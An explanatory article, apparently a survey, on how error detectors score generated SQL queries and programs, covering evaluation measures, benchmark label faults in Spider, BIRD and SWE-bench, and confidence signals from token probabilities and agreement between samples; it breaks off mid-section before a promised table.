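# Error detection in generated SQL and code: deciding which outputs a person should check

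## What an error detector for generated code does, and how it is scored

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that most relational databases accept. Code generation is the wider task of writing a program from a description in words. Large language models do both, and most of what they write now runs at the first attempt. But a query can run without error and still answer a different question from the one the user asked, and the user, who may not know SQL, sees only the result. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call such failures deceptive, because the data usually look plausible enough for people to act on them. An error detector estimates how likely a given output is to be wrong, so that people can check the doubtful outputs instead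 of checking everything or nothing.

### A query that runs and is wrong

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, explain the task with a table called Orders:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| order_id | unique number of the order |
| customer_id | number of the customer who placed it |
| order_date | date of the order |
| year | year taken from the date |
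| amount | total value of the order |

A description like this one, covering every table in a database with its columns and the links between tables, is the database's schema. Suppose a sales manager asks how many customers placed an order in 2023, and a model writes this:

```
SELECT COUNT(customer_id)
FROM Orders
WHERE year = 2023;
```

Each line is a clause, a part of the query with its own job. The FROM clause uses the right table and the WHERE clause keeps the right year. The mistake is in the SELECT clause, which counts one customer number per order, so a customer who ordered five times is counted five times. If 1,340 customers placed 1,912 orders that year, the manager sees 1,912, which doesn't look odd. The correct clause is `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`. This mistake is common enough that Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *LuthorSQL*, introduced it deliberately to train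 a detector. They switched COUNT and COUNT DISTINCT in their training queries, removed filters or altered sort orders, and kept the damaged queries that still ran and returned a different, wrong result. A Python program has the same fault if it takes the length of a list of customer numbers without first removing repeats.

The model itself may provide some evidence of the mistake. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After the opening bracket of COUNT, it might give `customer_id` a probability of 0.6 and `DISTINCT` 0.4, so the query could easily have gone the other way. Most systems can also draw tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same request, sent ten times, might produce six queries without DISTINCT and four with it. Comparing these queries can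 reveal the uncertainty without access to the probabilities, but it reveals nothing if the model makes the same mistake all ten times.

To know for certain whether the query is wrong, researchers need a correct answer to compare its result with. In text-to-SQL, that answer usually comes from a reference query, which a person wrote for the same question. If the two queries return the same result, the generated one is labelled "correct". For programs, researchers usually use a test case, which is an input with a known correct output. For example, given three orders from two customers, the program should return 2, but the faulty one returns 3. A manager with a new question has no reference query, as Shukla, Banerjee and Panda (2026) point out in *TraceSQL*, so a deployed system has to judge the query from the question, the database and the SQL alone. Researchers use reference queries to train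 and score a detector before anyone relies on it.

### Generator, detector and gate

A system that checks its own output has three parts. The generator writes the query or program. The detector gives it a score. The gate compares the score with a threshold and picks an action. For the manager's question it could

- deliver the figure of 1,912 as it stands;
- deliver it with a warning that the count may include repeat customers;
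- ask whether each customer should count once;
- send the query to an analyst for review;
- withhold the answer and tell the manager so.

The division matters because each part can fail on its own, and a team can replace one without changing the others. A detector may rank every bad query as riskier than every good one, while a badly placed threshold still lets half of the bad ones through. Alrashed and colleagues separate the parts further by running the detector in a fresh model instance that cannot see the generator's reasoning, arguing that a model reviewing its own reasoning tends to overlook its flaws.

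The system that Memon and colleagues built has all three parts. A small model with 7 billion parameters, which runs on an organisation's own hardware, proposes up to 32 queries for each question and executes them. A second component scores every candidate. The confidence score is the gap between the two best-scoring groups of candidates, where a group contains all the queries that return the same result. When the gap is below 3.0, the gate passes the question to a slower and more expensive agent running Claude Opus 5.5. On 227 questions, the small model answered nearly half by itself, and the system cost a third less than sending every question to Opus directly, at equal accuracy. The agent is sometimes wrong too, so somebody still has to decide whether to trust what it returns.

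### Scoring a detector on 1,000 queries

For example, a generator writes 1,000 queries, and 100 of them are wrong. The detector flags 150 queries, and the gate stops those and delivers the rest. Of the flagged queries, 70 turn out to be wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and stopped | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Delivered | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 30 wrong queries that got through are misses. The 80 right ones that the gate stopped are false alarms. Five measures follow from the same four cells:

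| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of wrong queries that the detector flags | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Precision | share of flagged queries that are wrong | 70 / 150 | 47% |
| Coverage | share of requests answered without a stop | 850 / 1,000 | 85% |
| Selective risk | share of delivered queries that are wrong | 30 / 850 | 3.5% |
| Marginal risk | share of all requests that end in a delivered wrong query | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |

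Recall and precision describe the detector's flags. Reviewers notice precision most directly, because slightly more than half of the queries sent to the analyst have nothing wrong with them. The other three measures describe how the whole system affects its users. The detector reduces the share of wrong answers from one in ten to about one in 28, but it stops 15% of requests.

The two risks are close in this table and can be far apart elsewhere. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out the difference formally. Let g(x) be a confidence score, high when an output looks safe, and let τ be the threshold above which the gate delivers. Then

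- selective risk = P(wrong | g(x) ≥ τ), the chance that an output is wrong given that the gate delivered it;
- marginal risk = P(wrong and g(x) ≥ τ), the chance that a request ends in an output that is both wrong and delivered.

Marginal risk, which Traub and colleagues call generalized risk, equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. In the table, that is 3.53% × 0.85 = 3%. A gate can therefore have a low marginal risk just because it answers very few queries. If it delivers 100 of the 1,000 queries and 10 of those are wrong, its marginal risk is 1%, although each delivered answer is as likely to be wrong as it would be with no detector. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) tested detectors on a generator that got only 45% of its questions right. At one setting, the best detector let the system answer 27% of questions with a selective risk of 24%. That gives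 a marginal risk of about 6.5%, even though nearly a quarter of the delivered answers were wrong. Marginal risk also counts every stopped query as harmless, which is true only if the reviewer catches the error and the user can wait.

All of these numbers are for a single threshold. To compare detectors before choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen right output as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The 1,000 queries contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the detector produces only a flag or no flag, it orders 70 × 820 = 57,400 pairs correctly and 30 × 80 = 2,400 the wrong way round, and it ties on the remaining 30,200. AUROC is then (57,400 + 15,100) / 90,000, or 0.81, close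 to the 0.82 of the best detector that Richardson tested. He also tested the obvious check, whether a query runs and returns any rows, and it scored 0.500, the same as guessing.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks outputs, so a detector can score well even when its stated probabilities are badly off. The accuracy of those probabilities is a separate property called calibration. Traub and colleagues also object that AUROC ignores how good the generator is. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.81 whether the generator gets half its queries wrong or one in fifty, though those two systems would need very different gates.

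### Spider and BIRD

Most of the evidence on text-to-SQL comes from two collections of questions with reference queries. For *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had 11 students spend about 1,000 hours writing and checking 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases from 138 subject areas. Models are tested on databases they did not see in training. The researchers also made the task cleaner than it would be in real work. They left out questions that need outside knowledge and vague questions, such as one asking for the most popular class at a university, since "popular" could refer to ratings or to enrolment. They also spelled out abbreviated column names, so that `stu_id` became "student id".

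*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that includes messy data. It has 12,751 question and query pairs over 95 databases, with 33.4 gigabytes of data from 37 professional fields. Salaries, for example, may be stored as text with a currency sign and commas, which a query must remove before averaging them. Many questions come with a written hint that supplies outside knowledge, such as the fact that only accounts of type "OWNER" qualify for a loan. People scored 92.96% with the hints and 72.37% without them. BIRD's official measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. Many of the reference queries are faulty.

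### How often generators are wrong in late 2026

When BIRD appeared, GPT-4 answered 54.89% of its test questions correctly. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on the public leaderboard was 82% by August 2026, and puts GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s. For *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026), from the same group, trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 to specialise in the task, using examples that experts had corrected. They sampled 16 queries per question and chose one from the largest group with matching results. This reached 93.0% and 94.2% on two versions of a BIRD subset with repaired labels. Those scores are level with the human score, but the comparison is approximate because the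 people took the original test.

Those results came under good conditions, and accuracy varies widely when the conditions change. The Claude Opus 5.5 agent in the study by Memon and colleagues scored 97.4% on the 227 questions mentioned earlier, which were relatively easy and concerned databases newer than its training data, but 77.26% on 796 questions from BIRD. On Spider 2.0, a successor to Spider built from enterprise work, a model from the same family as the record-setting one scored 37% on one part and 56% on another. In *FlinkEval* (2026), a test of SQL for data that arrives continuously, four frontier models passed 65% to 80% of requests, and GPT-6 Astra scored 83% on the simplest tier and 66% on the hardest. Models do worst when they aren't told what the columns mean. On hard questions with only a bare schema, the four models in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026),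 including Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, were right 14% to 37% of the time.

Not every organisation runs a frontier model. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a large enterprise put into production. The system had to answer within 15 seconds on ordinary processors, so the engineer chose an 8-billion-parameter model. It scored 79.9% on Spider and 25.3% on BIRD. The customer's acceptance test had set a target for Spider but not for BIRD.

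### Why a detector still matters when errors are rare

A detector is clearly useful when the generator is wrong a quarter of the time, but less obviously so when it is wrong on 2% of queries. Suppose the detector in the table still flags 70% of wrong queries and 80 in 900 right ones, but the generator improves until only 20 of 1,000 queries are wrong. The detector now catches 14 errors and raises 87 false alarms. Precision drops from 47% to 14%, so the analyst reads about seven flagged queries to find one mistake, even though the detector and its AUROC have not changed.

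Reading all 1,000 outputs would still be worse, because at five minutes each it would take 83 hours, compared with a little over eight for the 101 flagged ones. The workload also grows as models write more of the code. Reviewers won't stay attentive through that much reading to find 20 errors, so the realistic alternative to a detector is to check nothing, which would let through all 20 errors instead of six.

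The errors that remain are also harder to spot. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) tests models on MongoDB's query language. About 98.5% of the queries from Claude models ran, but the strongest of those models answered only 70% of questions correctly even with hints, so hardly any of its mistakes would have produced an error message. Richardson found signs that detectors struggle as generators improve. He kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge but changed the generator from GPT-4o-mini to the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, and the judge's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.68. His explanation that a judge weaker than the generator misses its subtler errors is reasonable, but one pair of older models is weak evidence for it.

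Zhu and Choi manually inspected every failure of their best model. They attributed 31% to real defects, most often a missing filter, such as one to exclude empty values. In the other 69%, the question was ambiguous, and the model had chosen a valid reading that differed from the one behind the reference query. An analyst who reviews such a query may find no fault in it. Only the person who asked the question knows which reading they meant, so the gate should often ask them.

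## Deciding which outputs count as wrong

Zhu and Choi traced 69% of their best model's failures to ambiguous questions, yet all of those outputs were labelled "wrong". Researchers train and evaluate error detectors on such labels. A labelling method can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, and the common methods differ in which mistake is more frequent.

### Exact match and execution match

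The oldest method, exact match, compares the generated query with the reference query as text. It rejects many correct queries, since SQL usually allows several ways to write the same thing. For example, a query can find the latest date by taking the maximum or by sorting the dates in descending order and keeping the first. The Spider benchmark originally used a looser version, which split both queries into clauses and accepted the same clauses in any order. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) applied this version to the output of 21 systems and found that it still wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

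Execution match runs both queries and compares the results. That takes care of rewording, but two different queries can return the same table by accident. Take the sales manager's question about how many customers placed an order in 2023, and suppose the test database holds only three orders:

| order_id | customer_id | year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2023 |
| 2 | 23 | 2023 |
| 3 | 17 | 2022 |

The reference query counts distinct customers in 2023 and returns 2. The faulty query without DISTINCT also returns 2, because nobody ordered twice that year. A query that counts distinct customers but forgets the year returns 2 as well, because the only customer from 2022 also ordered in 2023. All three get the label "correct". Adding a single row to the database is enough to expose either mistake:

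| Query | Three orders | With another 2023 order from customer 17 | With a 2022 order from customer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Without DISTINCT | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Without the year | 2 | 2 | 3 |

BIRD's official check is looser still. It compares only the sets of rows (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, *SpotIt*, 2025), so a query that lists every customer five times matches one that lists each customer once. Execution match can also be too strict. *SQLMorph* (2026) points out that it penalizes a harmless extra column as much as a real error.

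### Test suites with several databases

Ideally, a label would depend on whether the generated query P and the reference query Q are equivalent, meaning that P(D) = Q(D) for every possible database D. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of SQL queries. Zhong and colleagues approximate it with a distilled test suite, a small set of databases on each of which the two queries must return the same result.

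To build a suite, they make small changes to the reference query, one at a time, such as replacing > with >=, changing 34 to 33 or dropping a condition. This gives an average of 94 altered queries per reference. They then generate random databases that include values from the reference query and close variants of those values. They keep a database only if it separates the reference from an altered query that no earlier database could separate. In the example above, the last two databases would form a suite that rejects both faulty queries.

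For Spider's 1,034 development questions, the method kept an average of 42 databases per question. The random databases distinguished over 99% of the altered queries from their references, compared with 95% for the single database that came with the benchmark. Matching on one database had wrongly accepted an average of 6.5% of the 21 systems' queries, as judged by the suites, and 11.0% on the hardest questions. Klopfenstein and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy given constraints, to find any small database on which two queries differ. This test lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems on BIRD by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points.

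But stricter labels aren't necessarily truer. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, asked two SQL experts to judge 1,028 answers from two models to reworded Spider questions, without seeing the reference queries. The experts agreed with each other on right or wrong for 97.9% of the answers. They judged only 36% to 37% of the answers that the test suite rejected to be wrong, and 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Where the two experts agreed, matching on one database gave the same verdict as they did for 79% to 80% of answers, and the suite for only 74% to 77%. (The same study found that changing the labelling database also changes the risk that a system reports under an error guarantee.)

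A test suite can reject correct queries because its randomly generated databases may contain data that couldn't occur in practice. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball table in which a team has the higher score but isn't marked as the winner. A suite can also reject a correct query because the reference query is wrong. The two queries may return the same result by chance on one database but different results on others in the suite.

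### Types of silent error

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, built a benchmark for detectors rather than generators. It contains 1,019 right and 999 wrong queries for questions from BIRD. The wrong ones all run, as most wrong queries do: of the 667 errors that one generator made on BIRD, 658 were of this silent kind. The researchers sorted silent errors into nine categories with 31 subtypes:

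| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute (column) | 3 | returns a superhero's alias instead of the full name |
| Table | 5 | joins tables in a way that drops students without courses |
| Value | 2 | looks for '01/01/23' where the database stores '2023-01-01' |
| Operator | 2 | uses > where the question needs >= |
| Condition | 4 | forgets to exclude empty grades |
| Function | 7 | leaves out the rounding that the user asked for |
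| Clause | 2 | omits the grouping |
| Subquery | 3 | finds a student's number but not the name |
| Other | 3 | omits DISTINCT or sorts in the wrong direction |

Column and table errors were the most common. Six models then judged whether each query was correct, using the question and the schema. Their accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 76.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o flagged 85% of the wrong queries but also nearly a third of the right ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same accuracy but flagged 67% of the wrong queries and 14% of the right ones. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current detectors. The differences between error types are more informative. When a query lacked a condition that the question explicitly stated, the models identified that fault in 36% to 71% of cases. When the fault was in the use of DISTINCT, as in the manager's query, no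 model identified it in more than 7% of cases.

Two doctoral students removed faulty reference queries and ambiguous questions from this benchmark. The researchers then labelled the generated queries by execution match, so some wrong queries may still be labelled correct because they happened to return the same results as the reference queries.

### Faulty reference queries

Liu, Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the benchmarks' reference queries, and confirmed its findings by hand. They found 106 faulty references in BIRD's development set (6.9%) and 16 in Spider's (1.6%). One Spider reference looks up the phone number of a student called "timmothy", in lower case. The database stores "Timmothy", so the reference returns nothing, and a query that finds the number is marked wrong.

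Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found far more errors. They built an agent on OpenAI's o3 that could run its own test queries against the data, and SQL experts reviewed everything it flagged. The experts also searched for similar faults in related questions and added errors from an earlier audit. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 examples (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a part of Spider 2.0. The maintainers of Spider 2.0-Snow have since updated its reference queries.

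These rates include errors in the question and the hint as well as the SQL. About 30% of the faulty BIRD examples had an ambiguous question. The most common problem, in 58% of the faulty examples, was a reference query that did not match the meaning of the data or the schema, for instance by treating a forum post's editors as its owners. GPT-4o was given only the schema, which probably explains much of the gap between the two audits.

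To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and systems moved up or down by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL dropped from second to eleventh. The ranking on the original 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but at only 0.32 with the ranking after correction.

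With 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, so the exact rankings mean little. Some of the improvement came from rewriting unclear questions, which made the task easier. But correcting the reference query alone changed the grade on 12 of CHESS's answers from wrong to right. In five of those cases, the annotator had forgotten DISTINCT inside COUNT. A weaker system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake as the annotator on two of those questions and was marked correct. A detector trained on these labels would learn to treat the manager's faulty query as correct.

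### Labels from hidden tests

For programs, labels usually come from tests hidden from the generator. The best-known benchmark for larger tasks, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub. The generator writes a patch, a change to the project's code, and the patch counts as right if the project's tests pass. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so they don't necessarily catch other patches that are wrong. In one task, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

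That example comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which strengthened the tests much as Zhong and colleagues built their databases. A language model wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or about one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Because a model wrote the new tests, some may reject correct patches, although the method includes a step that loosens tests tied too closely to the original fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, based on running all of the developers' existing tests instead of only the test files changed with the fix.

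Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, such tests require particular implementation details or check functions that the task never mentions. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the two leading agents each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, so faulty tests may account for a good part of each agent's 104 failures.

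OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Yu, Cao and colleagues could strengthen its tests about as often as its predecessor's, so making tasks harder doesn't by itself make the labels better.

### What a "wrong" label can mean

A "wrong" label can hide three cases:

- **Generator mistake.** The request is clear, the reference is right and the output doesn't do what the user asked.
- **Ambiguous request.** The output follows one reasonable reading and the reference follows another.
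- **Faulty reference.** The output is right, but the reference query or the test isn't.

Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 queries that returned the same result as the reference query on BIRD's database but a different result on another database. They also examined the 36 questions for which all ten systems produced such queries. Liu, Qiao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort 521 answers that passed on one database but failed the test suite.

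| Answers | Generator mistake | Ambiguous request | Faulty reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klopfenstein and colleagues, 50 queries | 26% | 10% | most of the rest |
| Klopfenstein and colleagues, 36 questions | 2 | 3 | 31 |
| Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 521 answers | 26% | 37% | 21% |

The remaining 16% in the last row differed from the reference only on unrealistic test data. All of these answers had passed the ordinary check, so generator mistakes are probably more common among outputs that fail it. The model's sorting is also uncertain. Experts found a faulty reference in 55% of the questions the model had flagged for one, and in 20% of a comparison group without the flag.

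A detector should be able to catch the generator's mistakes, because the evidence is in the request, the database and the output. It can sometimes detect that a request is ambiguous, for example when repeated samples split between two readings, but it can't determine which reading the user meant. If a correct output is marked wrong because the reference answer is faulty, the detector can't find the fault, because it never sees the reference, and it shouldn't flag the output.

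Faulty reference answers can make a good detector look poor. Suppose a generator makes 20 real mistakes in 1,000 queries, and faulty references cause another 50 correct queries to be marked wrong. A perfect detector flags only the 20 real mistakes, so its measured recall is 20 out of 70, or 29%, and its AUROC is 0.64. As the generator improves, faulty references account for a larger share of the queries marked wrong.

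Teams can look for faulty references before they train or compare detectors. Judging by the 36 questions in the table, it may be best to start with questions where several independent systems all disagree with the reference. Jin and colleagues' agent cost $0.44 per BIRD question. Experts confirmed 83% of the examples it flagged, so a person still has to review its findings before changing a label.

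## Signals from the generator: token probabilities and agreement between samples

Once a team has labels it trusts, it can test how well a score predicts them. Two kinds of score can come from the generator alone, one based on its token probabilities and the other on agreement between repeated samples.

### Combining token probabilities

A generated query has one probability per token, and a detector has to turn them into a single number. Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, compared several ways to do this. For a query of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the main ones are

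- the product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which is the probability of writing exactly this query;
- the mean, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n;
- the minimum, which is the probability of the least certain token.

In the sales manager's faulty query, the model gave `customer_id` a probability of 0.6 and `DISTINCT` 0.4. Suppose the query has 20 tokens and the other 19 each had a probability of 0.99. Compare it with a longer query that is correct, with 80 tokens at 0.99 each:

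| | Faulty query, 20 tokens | Correct query, 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The product of the token probabilities ranks the correct query as riskier only because it is longer. The mean ranks the two correctly, but by a small margin, and the faulty query's one low-probability token would affect the mean less if that query were longer. The minimum works best here because that token happens to matter to whether the query is correct. But a harmless choice, such as whether to start a new line, can also produce a token with low probability, and the minimum treats both cases the same way.

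Ramachandran and Sarawagi used Llama 8B to compute token probabilities for queries that other models had written. On Spider, the product of the token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.689 for the minimum and 0.620 for the mean. On BIRD, the product was only slightly ahead of the mean, at 0.746 against 0.717, and the minimum reached 0.667. These three scores can be read as the chance that a query is correct only after someone rescales them against labelled outputs.

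### Ignoring tokens that don't affect the result

Many of the tokens in a query are spaces, brackets and optional words. The model usually gives these tokens high probabilities, which raise the mean and hide low probabilities on the few tokens that decide whether the query is right. If ten of the 20 tokens in the faulty query are formatting, leaving them out lowers its mean from 0.97 to 0.95. When the model gives formatting tokens low probabilities, they lower the mean and make a correct query look doubtful.

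Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, correct for both effects with a score that takes SQL's rules into account:

1. Drop tokens that can't change the result, such as extra spaces, redundant brackets and the optional word `AS`.
2. Add up the probabilities of spellings that differ only in case. If the model gave `SELECT` 0.55 and `select` 0.43, the token counts as 0.98.
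3. Adjust for order where it makes no difference, as in `WHERE a AND b` and `WHERE b AND a`.
4. Treat synonyms such as `!=` and `<>` as one choice.
5. Take the mean or the product of what remains.

They tested the score on four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four.

| Score | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, mean | 0.58–0.68 | 0.74–0.77 |
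| All tokens, product | 0.63–0.77 | 0.68–0.72 |
| SQL-aware, mean | 0.58–0.69 | 0.78–0.83 |
| SQL-aware, product | 0.65–0.80 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.63–0.72 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.55–0.61 | 0.56–0.63 |

Dropping the irrelevant tokens contributed most. Without that step, the AUROC of the SQL-aware mean on BIRD with GPT-3.5 fell by 5.7%. It fell by 3.8% without the case adjustment, and by about 1% or less without any one of the other adjustments.

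The product did better on Spider, where queries are short, and the mean did better on BIRD, where they are long. That fits the example above, but Ramachandran and Sarawagi found the product slightly ahead on BIRD too, so a team should try both on its own queries. All of these models are old. The companies behind the strongest current models often don't release token probabilities, but a team could have an open model score the finished query, as Ramachandran and Sarawagi did.

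Averaging causes the same problem in programs, where one wrong operator can break everything. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) measures uncertainty at each position by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and 0.67 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. (All entropies here use natural logarithms.) The method then averages only the five highest values in the program. With Qwen3-Coder-30B as the generator and tasks in C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, this gave AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the mean over all tokens. It also matters which tokens are uncertain. In a test on Python with Qwen3-14B, the entropy of code tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.716. For comment tokens it was 0.375, which is worse than guessing, because entropy in the comments tended to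 be higher when the program was right.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Token probabilities describe one particular wording, and a model can be unsure about the wording while being sure of the answer. Agreement avoids this by comparing results:

1. Send the same request K times, with enough randomness for the outputs to differ.
2. Run every query on the database.
3. Put queries that return the same result into one group.
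4. Divide the size of the group that contains the displayed answer by K.

Semantic entropy uses the same groups but a different formula, H = −Σ p_s log p_s, where p_s is the share of samples in group s. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) studied a production system that turned H into a confidence score, 1 − H / log K, where K is the number of samples. The score is 1 when all samples match and 0 when they all differ.

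Suppose five queries for the manager's question split four to one. Then H = −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50, and the score is 1 − 0.50/1.61 = 0.69. The formula uses only the group sizes, so the score is 0.69 whether the user sees the majority's answer or the odd one out. Agreement is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Other splits show what each measure leaves out:

| Split of five samples | Entropy score | Agreement, answer from largest group | Agreement, answer from smallest group |
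|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | – |
| 4 + 1 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 + 2 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Agreement is the more natural measure for deciding whether a person should check an answer, because it is the share of samples that match the answer shown. Entropy, unlike agreement, reflects whether the samples in the minority give the same alternative or different ones. Venkat and Anjali found that the two measures ranked answers almost equally well, probably because the answer shown usually comes from the largest group of matching samples.

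How a system uses agreement made much more difference. The production system took the lower of the entropy score and a checklist score, which dropped to zero for any unsupported claim, even one in the commentary around the answer. On Spider, with GPT-5.1 as the generator, the system's overall score had an AUROC of 0.566, compared with 0.749 for agreement alone. The researchers fixed a revised rule before generating any Spider answers. It shows an answer without a warning only if at least four of five samples agree and no check finds a problem. If only three agree, it adds a warning, and if fewer do, it withholds the answer. The new rule cut the share of correct answers withheld from 49.0% to 8.8%. Another model graded the answers, so these figures depend on the accuracy of its grading.

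The comparison of results in step 3 needs some tolerance. Venkat and Anjali allow extra columns and small rounding differences, so that two samples that give the same answer in different formats don't count as disagreeing. When running several queries would put too much load on the database, a detector can instead compare which tables, columns and values the queries mention. In tests by Entezari Maleki and colleagues, this gave AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.74 on BIRD, slightly lower than comparing results did. Richardson's model judges were better than agreement at ranking queries.

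### Grouping programs by what they do

A query has one result on a given database, but a program's output depends on its input. A detector therefore runs all the programs on the same set of inputs and groups those with identical outputs. This doesn't require the correct outputs. For example, if two programs count the manager's customers but only one removes repeats, both return 2 on the list [17, 23]. On [17, 17, 23], the one that removes repeats returns 2 and the other returns 3, so the detector separates them.

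The inputs therefore have to be varied enough to expose such differences. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses boundary cases, such as zero and the empty list, for half of its inputs and has a model write typical ones for the other half. It treats two programs as behaving alike on an input if they fail with the same type of error, but not if they both run out of time, because one may be stuck in a loop while the other is merely slow.

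*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) also measures how far apart the groups are. Each group other than the displayed program's adds to the score its share of the samples multiplied by the share of inputs on which it differs from the displayed program. (Crashes count slightly differently.) If one program in five differs from the displayed one on a single input out of ten, the score is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If it differs on all ten, the score is 0.2, although plain agreement is 0.8 in both cases.

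On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests, this score had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for four generators, including Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers created the inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs, which a deployed system wouldn't have. With inputs derived only from the function's interface, AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.84 to 0.79. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks often allow several valid outputs, AUROC was only 0.67, even after the researchers changed the grouping to account for those multiple valid outputs.

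### Combining signals and combining models

Token probabilities and behaviour can reveal different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. *Code Is More Than Text* uses three signals:

- the average of the five highest token entropies;
- the similarity of ten plans in plain language, which the model writes without seeing any code;
- the share of ten tests, written by the model itself, that the program passes.

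The weighted sum had an average AUROC of 0.776 over five models, compared with 0.696 for the strongest method borrowed from research on ordinary text. The signals overlap little, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.22 in one evaluation. The tests contributed the most for Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, where removing them lowered AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617. Removing either the plans or the entropies lowered it by less than 0.01. However, the same model writes the tests and the program, so a misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

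Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) use two models in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. To calculate what they call ensemble semantic entropy, they take half the samples from each model, pool the programs, group them by behaviour and compute the entropy across the groups. This pooled entropy equals the average entropy within each model plus a term for the disagreement between the models. If each model always gives the same answer but the two answers differ, the entropy within each model is zero but the pooled entropy is high.

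They tested it on LiveCodeBench with 12 programs per problem. They set each threshold so that the gate accepted only 5% of wrong outputs, and measured how many right ones it accepted:

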